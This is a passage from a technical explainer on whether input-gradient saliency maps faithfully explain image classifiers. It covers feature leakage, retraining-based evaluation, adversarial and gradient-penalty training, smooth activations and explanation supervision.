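| Two hidden layers, pictures of clothing | Mostly no better than random | Positive |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | Negative when keeping under 40% | Positive |
| ResNet18, ImageNet-10 | Negative when keeping under 40% | Positive |

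Not every convolutional network scored negative on ImageNet-10, which groups 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes. When Shah and colleagues kept 20% of the pixels, DenseNet-121 scored about −5 points after ordinary training, Inception v3 about 2 and VGG-11 about 1. Each scored roughly 15 after adversarial training. The results for ordinary training are therefore closer to random than to reversed. The ResNets showed the same pattern when Shah and colleagues differentiated the loss instead of the logit.

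### A digit and an uninformative patch

Nobody knows which pixels of a photograph a network uses, so Shah and colleagues also built a dataset in which the answer is known. Each BlockMNIST image has two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square with two diagonals, which is the same for both classes. The digit is at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

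Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy. Setting the uninformative patch to zero almost never changed the predicted class. Yet the input gradients of both a fully connected network and a ResNet18 marked the patch as well as the digit. The gradients of adversarially trained versions marked only the digit.

The researchers suspected that the gradients were marking places where the digit appears in other images, and they called this feature leakage. To check, they trained new networks on a version in which the digit is always at the top. These networks' gradients marked the digit and left the patch almost blank. The results also held for other pairs of digits and for a version with all ten.

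This comparison makes leftover initial weights an unlikely cause, because the networks in both versions started from random weights but only one group's gradients marked the patch. Shah and colleagues also found that gradients on the four image datasets were at least ten times as large after training as before, and uncorrelated with the earlier gradients. These results don't rule out leftover initial weights, because the trained later layers may combine those weights in a way that produces a gradient unlike the original.

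A convolutional network slides the same filters over the whole image, but this alone would not make it mark both blocks. ResNets trained with the digit at the top got only about 55% right when the digit was at the bottom, where guessing would get 50%. They had learned to read digits only at the top, so networks trained on both positions had to learn to read them at the bottom as well.

### What gradient descent maximises

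Shah and colleagues used a known implicit bias of gradient descent to explain leakage. Suppose the labels y are 1 and −1, the network has one output f(x), and the loss on each example is log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), which is cross-entropy for two classes. The margin is the smallest value of y f(x) over the training examples, so if it is positive, the network classifies every one of them correctly.

If a linear model has a positive margin, doubling its weights doubles every y f(x) and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise it. Under gradient descent, the weights grow without limit while their direction converges, as *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) explains. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that this direction gives the largest margin for weights of a given length.

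This happens because the examples closest to the decision boundary come to dominate the updates. An example's loss derivative is roughly exp(−y f(x)) in size when y f(x) is large. If two examples have y f(x) equal to 1 and 2, and the weights then grow tenfold, the values become 10 and 20. The closer example's loss derivative is then about 22,000 times as large as the other's, so further training mostly improves the worst case. Soudry and colleagues showed that this process is very slow, with the direction of the weights converging only logarithmically in the convergence of the loss.

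*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) extended the result to networks with one hidden layer of infinite width. For these networks, the limit of training is the function with the largest margin for a given total of squared weights in both layers. Unlike a linear model, such a network can have a different gradient at each input, so maximising the margin could in principle favour gradients that mark the right feature.

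Their theorem has important conditions:

- The starting weights must cover every direction.
- The network's direction must converge, which they leave as an open question.
- The activation function must be smooth enough to exclude the ReLU. A separate theorem covers the ReLU under an assumption that they call "arguably too strong".

The theorem also describes only the end of training. When Chizat and Bach started a ReLU network from very large weights, it first approached the max-margin solution for its initial tangent kernel, and only later the solution in the theorem. Training only the output layer leads to a third solution. The ResNets that Shah and colleagues tested matched the theory less closely, since they had many layers and weight decay, and training stopped early if the loss fell below 0.001.

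### The feature leakage theorem

Shah and colleagues prove their theorem for a simplified version of BlockMNIST. Each input consists of d blocks of numbers, where d is even. One block, chosen at random from the first half, contains y u plus noise, where y is the label and u is a fixed unit vector. All the other blocks contain only noise. The noise in each block has length at most η, with η < 1/(10d).

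For this distribution, there is a maximum-margin classifier whose input gradient of the loss, on every input, has

- the same non-zero length in each of the first d/2 blocks, and
- length zero in each of the remaining d/2 blocks.

So the gradient separates blocks that can carry the label from blocks that never do, but it doesn't show which block carries it in a given image.

The proof constructs a network with two kinds of hidden unit, one with input weights proportional to z and the other with input weights proportional to −z. The vector z contains a copy of u in each of the first d/2 blocks and zeros elsewhere. Every input gradient is a combination of the units' input weights, so it is always a multiple of z. Most of the proof shows that no other network has a larger margin.

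The theorem shows that such a maximum-margin classifier exists, but not that it is unique. It also relies on Chizat and Bach's assumptions of infinite width and convergence, and the difficulty about the ReLU applies here too because the proof uses the ReLU. An experiment with a finite network supports the result. With ten blocks of one number each and no noise, a ReLU network with 10,000 hidden units classified every test example correctly, and its gradients weighted all five possible signal positions equally.

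### Five coordinates

A smaller example shows why a large margin can favour leakage. Let the input have five coordinates, one of which holds the label, 1 or −1, while the other four are zero. Now compare two functions that classify every input correctly:

s(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

t(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(xᵢ − 0.35) − ReLU(−xᵢ − 0.35)]

The function t ignores any coordinate smaller than 0.35 in size and subtracts 0.35 from the size of the rest.

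| | Sum, s | Thresholded sum, t |
|---|---|---|
| Output at (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.65 |
| Input gradient there | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Margin | 1 | 0.65 |
| Worst-case margin if each coordinate can change by 0.35 | −0.75 | 0.30 |

The sum has the larger margin, but its gradient is the same everywhere, so it can't be used to locate the label. The thresholded version has the ideal gradient, but thresholding removes part of its output.

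Comparing these margins is only fair if the functions require the same total of squared weights, since doubling t would raise its margin to 1.3. A network can compute s on these inputs with two hidden units and a total of about 4.9, whereas t takes ten units and about 21.2. The margin per unit of squared weight is then 0.20 for s and 0.03 for t, so the sum's relative advantage is larger than the table suggests. The sum has a smaller total because the same two units serve all five positions.

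Gradient descent's updates give the same result. In a linear model that starts from zero, the input gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Here each example raises the weight of the coordinate that holds its label, whether the label is 1 or −1, so the gradient at any one input also includes weight on coordinates that hold the label in other examples.

Suppose an adversary can change each coordinate by up to 0.35. At (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the worst change lowers all five coordinates, so the sum falls by 5 × 0.35 = 1.75, to −0.75, which has the wrong sign. For t, the four empty coordinates fall to −0.35 and still contribute nothing, while the signal falls to 0.65 and contributes 0.30. Adversarial training maximises this worst-case margin, so it can reverse the preference. In the experiment with ten coordinates, networks trained against changes of 0.35 had gradients that marked only the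 signal. Shah and colleagues could not derive the maximum-margin solution for this case. They conjecture that, for changes close to 0.5, each hidden unit in that solution responds to one coordinate and ignores values below a third.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) found a related bias in *Feature Averaging*. They proved that when data has several distinguishing features, gradient descent drives each hidden unit's weights towards an average of those features, even though the network could detect each one separately. An adversary can fool such a network by subtracting a little of every feature at once.

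### Sensitivity is not use

A defender of input gradients can reply that the gradient (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) is correct, because slightly raising the second coordinate of (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) would raise the sum as much as raising the first. Similarly, drawing faint strokes of a digit over the patch in a BlockMNIST image might well change the score, because the network has learned to recognise digits there. A derivative measures only this sensitivity, so it doesn't imply that the network used the patch to classify the image.

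Shah and colleagues accept that this behaviour seems natural in hindsight, but they object that people use saliency maps to find the parts of an image that led to a prediction. A user who sees a bright patch will therefore conclude that it contributed to the prediction. The two sides disagree only about what a map is for, not about the network, so both can be right.

Measuring contribution instead of sensitivity removes the leakage in the five-coordinate example. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero both give (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) for the sum, because the empty coordinates are zero. This doesn't help on BlockMNIST, because the patch has bright pixels. Shah and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion all marked both blocks.

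The occlusion result complicates the reply, because occlusion uses no derivatives. If covering part of the patch changes the output, the patch has some effect on the score, even though blanking it out almost never changes the predicted class. It is hard to know how much the changes in output matter without knowing how large they are relative to those for the digit.

The leakage in the theorem can bring DiffROAR closer to zero, but something else must have made it negative for the ResNets on photographs. In the theorem's setting, with ten coordinates and no noise, suppose we keep the two coordinates with the largest gradients and break ties at random. They include the signal two times in five, so a retrained network that guesses on the rest can reach 40% + ½ × 60% = 70% accuracy. The two coordinates with the smallest gradients never include the signal, so keeping them gives 50% accuracy. DiffROAR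 is then 20 points, compared with 50 for a perfect ranking.

### Objections to retraining scores

One possible explanation for a negative DiffROAR score is the test itself. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of the mask can reveal the class. If the blanked-out pixels trace the outline of a bird, the retrained network can recognise the bird from the outline alone. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that accuracy after retraining then no longer measures how much information the removal destroyed. In DiffROAR, this would produce a negative score if the shapes of masks that keep low-gradient pixels revealed more about the class than the shapes of masks that keep high-gradient pixels.

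Even when pixels are removed from every image by the same method, their positions differ from image to image and can reveal the class. Shah and colleagues argue that the method cannot matter, since they treat every image alike, and they got the same results on CIFAR-10 with random noise in place of zeros. But noise, though it makes the positions harder to see, need not hide them, because it stands out against a smooth photograph.

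The method also assumes that the new network learns from the same features as the old one, which it may not. Shah and colleagues call this assumption the major limitation of their method. They give the example of a dataset in which all features are positive for one class and negative for the other. Any single feature is enough to identify the class, so every ranking gets the same score, even one that perfectly describes a network that uses only one feature.

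Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) add an objection about signs in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*. The original remove-and-retrain test removes the features with the highest signed scores first, so features with large negative scores remain, and these can be very informative. If a feature raises the logit of the correct class by 1 and that of a rival by 3, it lowers the correct class's probability and may get a negative score, although it belongs to the object in the picture. A new network can still learn from such features after the stronger evidence is removed. This objection cannot explain the negative DiffROAR scores, because Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of the gradient and ignored its sign.

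Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked features instead of removing them, and retraining only the network's last layer. The hidden layers don't change, so the result depends more on what the original network had learned. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, the test is about 100 times faster than full retraining. Only Integrated Gradients was clearly better than random on all three datasets (digits, CIFAR-10 and another set of photographs), so the plain input gradient was again not reliably informative.

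But their argument that the new test is better is partly circular. They expected Integrated Gradients to come first on theoretical grounds, and when it did, they took this as support for the test. They also replaced removed pixels with the baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, which may favour that method.

### Evidence from newer networks

Most of the direct DiffROAR evidence comes from convolutional networks, and no one appears to have repeated the test on vision transformers. In the closest experiment, Cai and colleagues applied their own faster test to Swin-T, an image transformer. Integrated Gradients did well on a ResNet50 but was almost indistinguishable from a random ranking on Swin-T. Adding noise to the points along its integration path restored much of its performance.

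They suggest two causes. The output may barely change along most of the path, so that uninformative gradients dominate the average, or the effects of different features may cancel, as in the function (x₁ − x₂)². On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two features are always equal and the gradient is zero, so both get a score of zero even though the function depends on both. Either cause would come from how the attribution method samples the function and would be separate from feature leakage.

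Other recent work leaves the assumption largely untested. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that, across several architectures, gradients look like noise in ordinary networks and like the edges of the image in robust ones. An edge detector's output would look similar, so this resemblance is not evidence that the gradients mark the features the network uses. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses remove-and-retrain on CIFAR-10, but to compare attribution methods with one another. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) sets out a comparison of 13 attribution methods on eight convolutional and transformer networks, using pretrained classifiers without retraining them.

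Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) retested BlockMNIST more directly in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*. They trained a network to 99.17% accuracy on it and found that Integrated Gradients still marked the patch. They interpret this as the network relying on the patch for its predictions. But in the original experiment, blanking out the patch almost never changed the predicted class, which contradicts their interpretation, at least for the networks in that experiment.

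Yang and colleagues then edited the trained network, changing the weights of selected layers so that an image with the patch produced the same activations as a copy without it. Editing with a single pair of images lowered their measure of leakage from 3.60 to 2.42, while accuracy fell only to 99.03%. A small change to the weights therefore produced a network with a third less leakage and nearly the same accuracy, which ordinary training had not done.

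## Which changes to training make input gradients more informative?

Yang and colleagues reduced leakage by editing a finished network. Developers can also change training, for instance by adding an input-gradient term to the loss. The method in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) instead leaves training unchanged and suppresses the noise afterwards, as SmoothGrad does.

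Changing the training objective produces a different network, so the new network's saliency maps don't explain the one that ordinary training would have produced. If the new maps look cleaner, the network may use different features, or its maps may only look more like photographs.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst small alteration of each example:

min_θ E[ max ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ],  with the maximum over all δ whose entries are at most ε in size

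For small δ, the loss at x + δ is approximately ℓ(x) + δ · ∇_x ℓ. To make this as large as possible, the adversary moves every feature by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. The worst-case loss is then about

ℓ(x) + ε Σ_i |∂ℓ/∂x_i|

To first order, adversarial training is therefore ordinary training plus a penalty on the input gradient. In the network with weight matrix W from the first section, the input gradient of the loss at (2, 1) was (−0.54, 0.81). With ε = 0.1, the formula predicts that the worst alteration, which moves the input to (1.9, 1.1), raises the loss by 0.13. The true rise is 0.16.

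Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, worked out what this does to a model with one layer. Let the label y be 1 or −1 and the loss be g(−y wᵀx), where g is convex and never decreases. The worst-case loss is then exactly g(ε Σ_i |w_i| − y wᵀx), and a gradient step with learning rate 1 changes each weight by

g′ · (y x_i − ε sign(w_i))

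Ordinary training has only the first term. Its average, the mean of y x_i, measures how strongly the feature is associated with the label. Chalasani and colleagues prove that if a feature is centred and independent of the others within each class, its weight shrinks on average in adversarial training whenever this strength is below ε. Suppose ε is 0.3 and two features have strengths of 1 and 0.1. When the weights are near zero, ordinary training pushes both up, in proportion to 1 and 0.1. Adversarial training pushes the first up in proportion to 0.7 and pulls the second back towards zero in proportion to 0.2.

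For a one-layer model F, Integrated Gradients divides F(x) − F(x′) among the features in proportion to w_i(x_i − x′_i). A feature with zero weight gets a score of zero, so sparser weights produce sparser attributions, which faithfully describe a model that uses fewer features.

A one-layer model can only drop a feature for all inputs at once. In the earlier example with five coordinates, one of which holds the label, each coordinate has a strength of only 0.2, so the best linear model against changes of 0.35 sets every weight to zero. The thresholded function from that example avoids this, but it needs hidden units.

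Chalasani and colleagues tested deeper networks too. They measured sparseness with the Gini index, which is near 0 if all features have equally large scores and near 1 if a few features have almost the whole total. For comparison, they also trained networks with an ordinary penalty on the absolute size of the weights:

| Dataset | Rise in Gini index, adversarial training | Accuracy lost | Rise in Gini index, weight penalty | Accuracy lost |
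|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Pictures of clothing | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushrooms (one layer) | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spam (one layer) | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

The weight penalty works almost as well for one-layer models, as the theory suggests, but hardly at all for the image networks. Something other than sparse weights must therefore make the deeper networks' attributions sparse, and the theorem doesn't show what it is. The Gini index also doesn't depend on which features have the high scores, so a method that gave the whole score to one pixel chosen at random would have an index close to 1.

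They also prove that, for one-layer models, adding a penalty for unstable explanations to the ordinary loss gives exactly the adversarial loss. The penalty uses Integrated Gradients to score how much each feature contributes to the change in loss from an input x to an altered input x′, adds up the absolute scores, and takes the largest total over all permitted alterations. At the alteration that raises the loss most, every feature contributes to the rise, so all the scores are positive and, by completeness, add up to the rise in loss. By convexity, no other permitted alteration gives a larger total.

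### Did the network change, or only its map?

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that SmoothGrad maps of adversarially trained networks were sparser and followed the outlines of objects. They then checked by other means whether the networks depended on outlines. One test used style transfer, which repaints a photograph with a different texture but roughly keeps its shapes. For each network, they took the test photographs it had classified correctly and measured how many it still recognised after repainting. These are the results on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes:

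| Training | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Still recognised after repainting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.0% | 7.3% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | about 60% | 7.2% |
| Adversarial, smallest alterations | 69.4% | 18.3% |
| Adversarial, largest alterations | 54.4% | 18.8% |

The network whose training was stopped early shows that lower accuracy alone doesn't produce the effect. Adversarially trained networks depend less on texture, so their maps changed at least partly because the networks themselves changed. This is good evidence that the new maps are faithful to the new networks, but those maps would explain little about why an ordinary network mistakes one texture for another.

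The smallest alterations produced most of the gain on repainted photographs and lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points. Larger ones lowered it far more, and on CIFAR-10 the largest reduced it from 94.5% to 86.3%. The replay method of Shafahi and colleagues avoids most of the extra computation.

### Treating logits as a model of the data

Srinivas and Fleuret proposed an interpretation of the logits that gives a meaning to the shared shift that softmax ignores. Define a joint density of inputs and classes by

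p(x, y = i) = exp(f_i(x)) / Z

where f_i is the logit of class i and Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Dividing by the sum over classes gives the usual softmax probabilities, so any classifier whose Z is finite contains such a density. If the classes are equally common, then

∇f_i(x) = ∇ log p(x | y = i)

because Z doesn't depend on x. The logit's input gradient points towards inputs that the implicit density rates as more typical of the class. Adding a function to every logit changes how probable the network considers each image, but not how it classifies the image.

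Srinivas and Fleuret suspected that input gradients look structured when the implicit density resembles the real distribution of images. To test this, they increased the resemblance with score matching, which penalises the difference between the two log-densities' gradients:

E[ ½‖∇ log p_θ(x) − ∇ log p_data(x)‖² ] = E[ tr ∇² log p_θ(x) + ½‖∇ log p_θ(x)‖² ] + constant

The right side doesn't contain the unknown true density. Its second term is lower when the gradients at the training images are small, and its first, the sum of the second derivatives, is lower when the density falls away around those images. A bell curve centred at zero, with log-density −ax²/2 plus a constant, shows how the two terms balance. If the data have variance s², the right side is −a + ½a²s², which is smallest at the correct value, a = 1/s².

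Second derivatives take a lot of computation in a large network, so Srinivas and Fleuret estimated the first term from the average change in the logit when they added noise v with a small standard deviation σ:

h(x) = (2/σ²) E[f_i(x + v) − f_i(x)]

The training loss adds λ(h + ½‖∇f_i‖²) to the cross-entropy, with a small penalty on h² to stop the density from collapsing into a sharp peak at each training image. The method also requires replacing the ReLU with a smooth function, because a ReLU network's second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

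For comparison, they trained one network with only a penalty on the size of the gradient, and another to make the density worse by raising h. To see what each density had learned, they started from random inputs, followed the gradient of a class's logit uphill and asked an independent classifier to identify the resulting images:

| Training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | Generated images assigned to the intended class |
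|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Worsened density | 74.87% | 16.40% |

The input gradients changed as predicted. Score matching and the gradient penalty produced maps that looked more like the objects in the photographs, and the network with the worsened density had the noisiest maps. The ordinary network's density was also poor, and assigned higher probability to photographs with added noise than to the originals.

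Srinivas and Fleuret then replaced the lowest-ranked pixels in each photograph with the photograph's average colour and measured accuracy. In one version of this test, the maps came from all four networks, but only the ordinary network classified the altered photographs. It stayed more accurate with maps from the score-matched or gradient-penalised network than with its own. Those two networks' maps can't contain anything peculiar to the ordinary network, so a map probably does well on this test by locating the object, which every accurate network needs to use. The result also suggests that an ordinary network's gradients are a poor guide to the effect of large deletions.

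Even when logits describe the density of the data perfectly, their gradients may not explain the classification well. For example, suppose a single feature is normally distributed with variance 1 in each of two equally common classes, with mean 1 in one class and −1 in the other. The logits −(x − 1)²/2 and −(x + 1)²/2 describe both densities exactly. The logits x and −x don't describe the densities, but they give the same class probabilities.

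| At x = 3 | Exact density model | Logits x and −x |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first class | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Slope of the first logit | −2 | 1 |
| Slope of the first logit minus the second | 2 | 2 |

Raising x makes the first class more probable, but the exact density model's logit for that class falls, because x = 3 is already further out than most members of the class. The logit's gradient correctly describes what is typical of the class, but it has the wrong sign for explaining the decision.

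Srinivas and Fleuret similarly advise against explaining classifiers with logit gradients and, where people can't avoid it, recommend using only score-matched or gradient-penalised networks. They don't explain why the simple penalty produced better images than score matching while reducing accuracy a quarter as much. The penalty may also leave some weaknesses in place. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) argues that penalising the gradient for one class at a time allows the network to keep relying on fragile features specific to that class.

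### Removing the gradient that leads off the data

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation for the success of the plain penalty. The parts of the input gradient along the data manifold and off it are perpendicular, so the penalty splits in two:

λ‖∇f‖² = λ‖∇_on f‖² + λ‖∇_off f‖²

Reducing the gradient along the manifold raises the classification loss, because the network needs some of it to distinguish one realistic image from another. A moderate penalty should therefore remove mostly the off-manifold part, which can shrink without raising the loss on realistic data.

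The two thermometers that always agree show this in a linear model. Let w₁ + w₂ be the response to the shared temperature, scaled so that its mean square is 1. The penalised objective is

½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

Training from the weights (1, −1) until they stop changing gives:

| λ | Input gradient | Response to one degree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 |
| 0.01 | (0.495, 0.495) | 0.99 |
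| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 |

Each of the three gradients describes its own model exactly. The small penalty produced a model whose gradient is easier to interpret, because the model no longer responds to differences between the thermometers' readings, which never occur. The large penalty also made the model underestimate every change in temperature.

Srinivas and colleagues prove that aligned gradients and robustness to off-manifold noise are the same property when the noise is small. Adding Gaussian noise u with a small standard deviation σ to the input changes the output by about ∇f · u, whose mean square is σ²‖∇f‖². Adding only the off-manifold part of the noise gives a mean square of σ²‖∇_off f‖². Dividing the second mean square by the first gives the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. On the artificial digits of Bordt and colleagues, adversarial training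 reduced this share from about 90% to about 54%. It also prevented the late decline in alignment that they saw in ordinary training.

To see how much robustness is best, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of gradient penalty, adversarial training or random noise. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder and measured the output's response to noise along it and off it. Each method went through three regimes:

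- With weak robustness, the networks were accurate but responded more to off-manifold noise than to noise along the manifold.
- With intermediate robustness, the off-manifold response had fallen below the other, which had hardly changed. The networks were still accurate.
- With excessive robustness, the response along the manifold fell as well, and accuracy dropped steeply.

The input gradients looked most like images in the intermediate regime. Weaker regularisation leaves off-manifold noise that obscures the structure, while stronger regularisation has little off-manifold gradient left to remove and so suppresses the part of the gradient that distinguishes the classes. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that training should not make a network more robust than the best possible classifier would be. They acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training must behave this way.

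Their measure of alignment needs some caution because it compares each input gradient with an estimate of ∇ log p(x | y) from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. The ideal reference would be the gradient of the best possible classifier's probability, but nobody has that classifier. Both reference gradients lie along the manifold, but they had opposite signs in the bell-curve example. The peak in alignment therefore shows when a classifier's gradients most resemble an image generator's, which need not be when they best explain the classifier's decisions.

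In a more direct test of behaviour, they added the letter "A" to pictures of digits as a distractor that doesn't affect the label, then put noise on either the letter or the digit. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the relative difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. This fits their theorem that the best possible classifier has no gradient on parts of the image that carry no information about the class. The theorem is less useful where there are no such parts, as in a large collection of varied photographs, where even the background can help to identify the class.

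### How much does a meaningful appearance prove?

Bordt and colleagues asked people to compare complete attribution maps as well as their separate parts. Given two randomly chosen attributions for the same digit, participants judged the more aligned one to be more structured in 315 of 600 trials and the less aligned one in 143. On CIFAR-10, they judged that gradient × input highlighted the object better than the plain gradient in 217 of 300 trials and worse in 36. The CIFAR-10 result is harder to interpret because gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the photograph itself.

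Participants in these trials didn't know that the pictures were explanations, so their answers measure only how the pictures looked. Bordt and colleagues point out that a random vector along the manifold also looks structured, though it has nothing to do with any network. Such a vector would therefore fail a weight randomisation test.

Bordt and colleagues ranked the pixels of artificial digits by how closely each pixel's direction followed the data manifold, without using a classifier. This ranking beat every attribution method they tested with remove-and-retrain, but it would fail on pictures that contain an irrelevant second object. They conclude that alignment with the manifold is necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient.

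### Smoother activation functions

A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, so a ReLU network's input gradient can change abruptly between neighbouring inputs. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, replaced the ReLU with the softplus function:

softplus(z) = ln(1 + exp(βz)) / β

The slope of softplus rises gradually. With β = 10, it goes from 0.1 to 0.9 as z increases by 0.44, and with β = 0.9 the same rise takes an increase of 4.9. As β grows, softplus approaches the ReLU.

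They analysed the effect by splitting functions and maps into waves. A map that alternates between bright and dark from one pixel to the next has a lot of power at high frequencies, while a smooth map has little. Expected frequency summarises this in one number:

EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

Here S(ω) is the share of the map's power at frequency ω. A map with 90% of its power at frequency 1 and 10% at frequency 10 has an expected frequency of 1.9.

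Differentiation amplifies high frequencies, since the derivative of sin(ωx) is ω cos(ωx). *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) describes the gradient as a high-pass filter for this reason, and averaging over noisy inputs as a low-pass filter. Consider

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(100x)

The wave never changes the output by more than 0.01, but it makes the slope, 1 + cos(100x), vary between 0 and 2. SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation 0.1 multiplies the wave's contribution to the slope by exp(−50), so it returns a slope of almost exactly 1.

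A network trained with a smooth activation might learn the function x instead, and its plain gradient would also be 1. The two explanations are the same, but SmoothGrad's leaves out part of what the original network does. Mehrpanah and colleagues call this difference the explanation gap and define it as the squared distance between the network's gradient and the gradient of the smoother function that the method actually explains, summed over the data. In the example, the average squared error is ½ for SmoothGrad and zero for the plain gradient of the smooth network.

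For most methods nobody can write the smoother function down, so they used the change in expected frequency as a substitute. These are their results for a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, in the paper's scaled units:

| Method | ReLU: expected frequency | ReLU: gap | Softplus, β = 0.9: expected frequency | Softplus: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
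| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

Smoothing during training reduced the expected frequency of the plain gradient by almost half, more than SmoothGrad did on the ReLU network. Smoothing after training also requires choosing how much noise to add, and *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* shows that this choice can determine whether a pixel appears important in a variant of SmoothGrad.

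A gap of zero does not guarantee that a map is a good explanation. The input gradient has a gap of zero by definition, for any network. The substitute measure also does not account for position. Shifting every map to one side would leave its expected frequency unchanged, so the gap would be zero even if the maps highlighted the wrong objects. Guided backpropagation has a gap of 0.000 on the softplus network, even though its maps can be insensitive to the last layers.

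The softplus networks learned more slowly, so Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a fixed validation accuracy for each dataset. This makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show how smoothness would affect accuracy after full training. They also didn't test whether the smoother networks relied on more sensible features. The results support the narrower claim that a network can have a simple input gradient without processing that departs from the network's function.

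The change may matter less for transformers. In pretrained ImageNet classifiers, SmoothGrad changed the expected frequency by 0.017 for a ResNet-50 but by only 0.001 for a vision transformer. The transformer already used a smooth activation function, though further comparisons suggested that its architecture mattered more than its activation.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

Explanation supervision tries to change what a network uses by changing its explanation. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed the loss

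cross-entropy + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)² + λ₂‖θ‖²

The entry A_nd is 1 if a person has marked feature d as irrelevant to example n, and 0 otherwise. The middle term penalises input gradients at the marked features. Minimising it by gradient descent requires differentiating the input gradient with respect to the weights. Using log-probabilities prevents the network from satisfying the penalty by shifting all the logits.

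Ross and colleagues penalise large gradients on irrelevant features. They don't reward large gradients on relevant features, because a relevant feature can rightly have a small gradient when the input is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large its gradient should be.

Ross and colleagues first tested the idea on small colour images that either of two rules could reliably classify. In one class, the four corners were all the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row were all different colours. In the other, neither was true. Networks trained the ordinary way learned the corner rule every time. When they marked the corners as irrelevant, the network learned the other rule. This took about 1,000 marked examples, or 50 if every training batch included some.

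A more realistic test, Decoy MNIST, put a grey square in a corner of each digit picture. The square's shade depended on the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but 55% in the test, compared with 96% for a network trained without the squares. Ross and colleagues report that penalising gradients at the squares overcame the problem. Test accuracy is better evidence than the gradients that a network ignores the squares, because a network that still used them would make mistakes when their shades were random.

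A small gradient does not rule out reliance. Suppose a shortcut feature is always 0 in one class and 2 in the other, and a network computes

ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(x − 1.5)

The output is 0 for the first class and 1 for the second, so the network separates them using the shortcut alone. But the function is flat at the inputs 0 and 2, so the gradient penalty is zero on every training example and training leaves the network as it is. Heo and colleagues exploited a similar freedom when they fine-tuned networks to hide which pixels the networks used.

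Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalise the largest gradient in a neighbourhood:

ℓ + λ max ‖m ⊙ ∇_x f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖,  with the maximum over all ξ shorter than ε

Here m marks the irrelevant features and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so the search changes only those features. If the maximum is at most δ, moving the marked features by a distance of up to ε changes the output by at most δε. In the example above, a search with ε = 0.6 reaches the sloping part of the function from both 0 and 2 and finds a gradient of 1.

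An exact search is intractable for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues tried random sampling, a gradient-based search and a method that calculates an upper bound. Across image and text datasets, they report 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods and an average gain of 6 percentage points in accuracy. Marking a fifth of the training examples was enough. They also argue that the original penalty works well only with strong weight decay, which smooths the network but also makes the relevant features harder to learn. The developers ran these comparisons themselves, but they measured predictions on test data rather than the appearance of maps, so the results are evidence that the networks' reliance on shortcuts changed.

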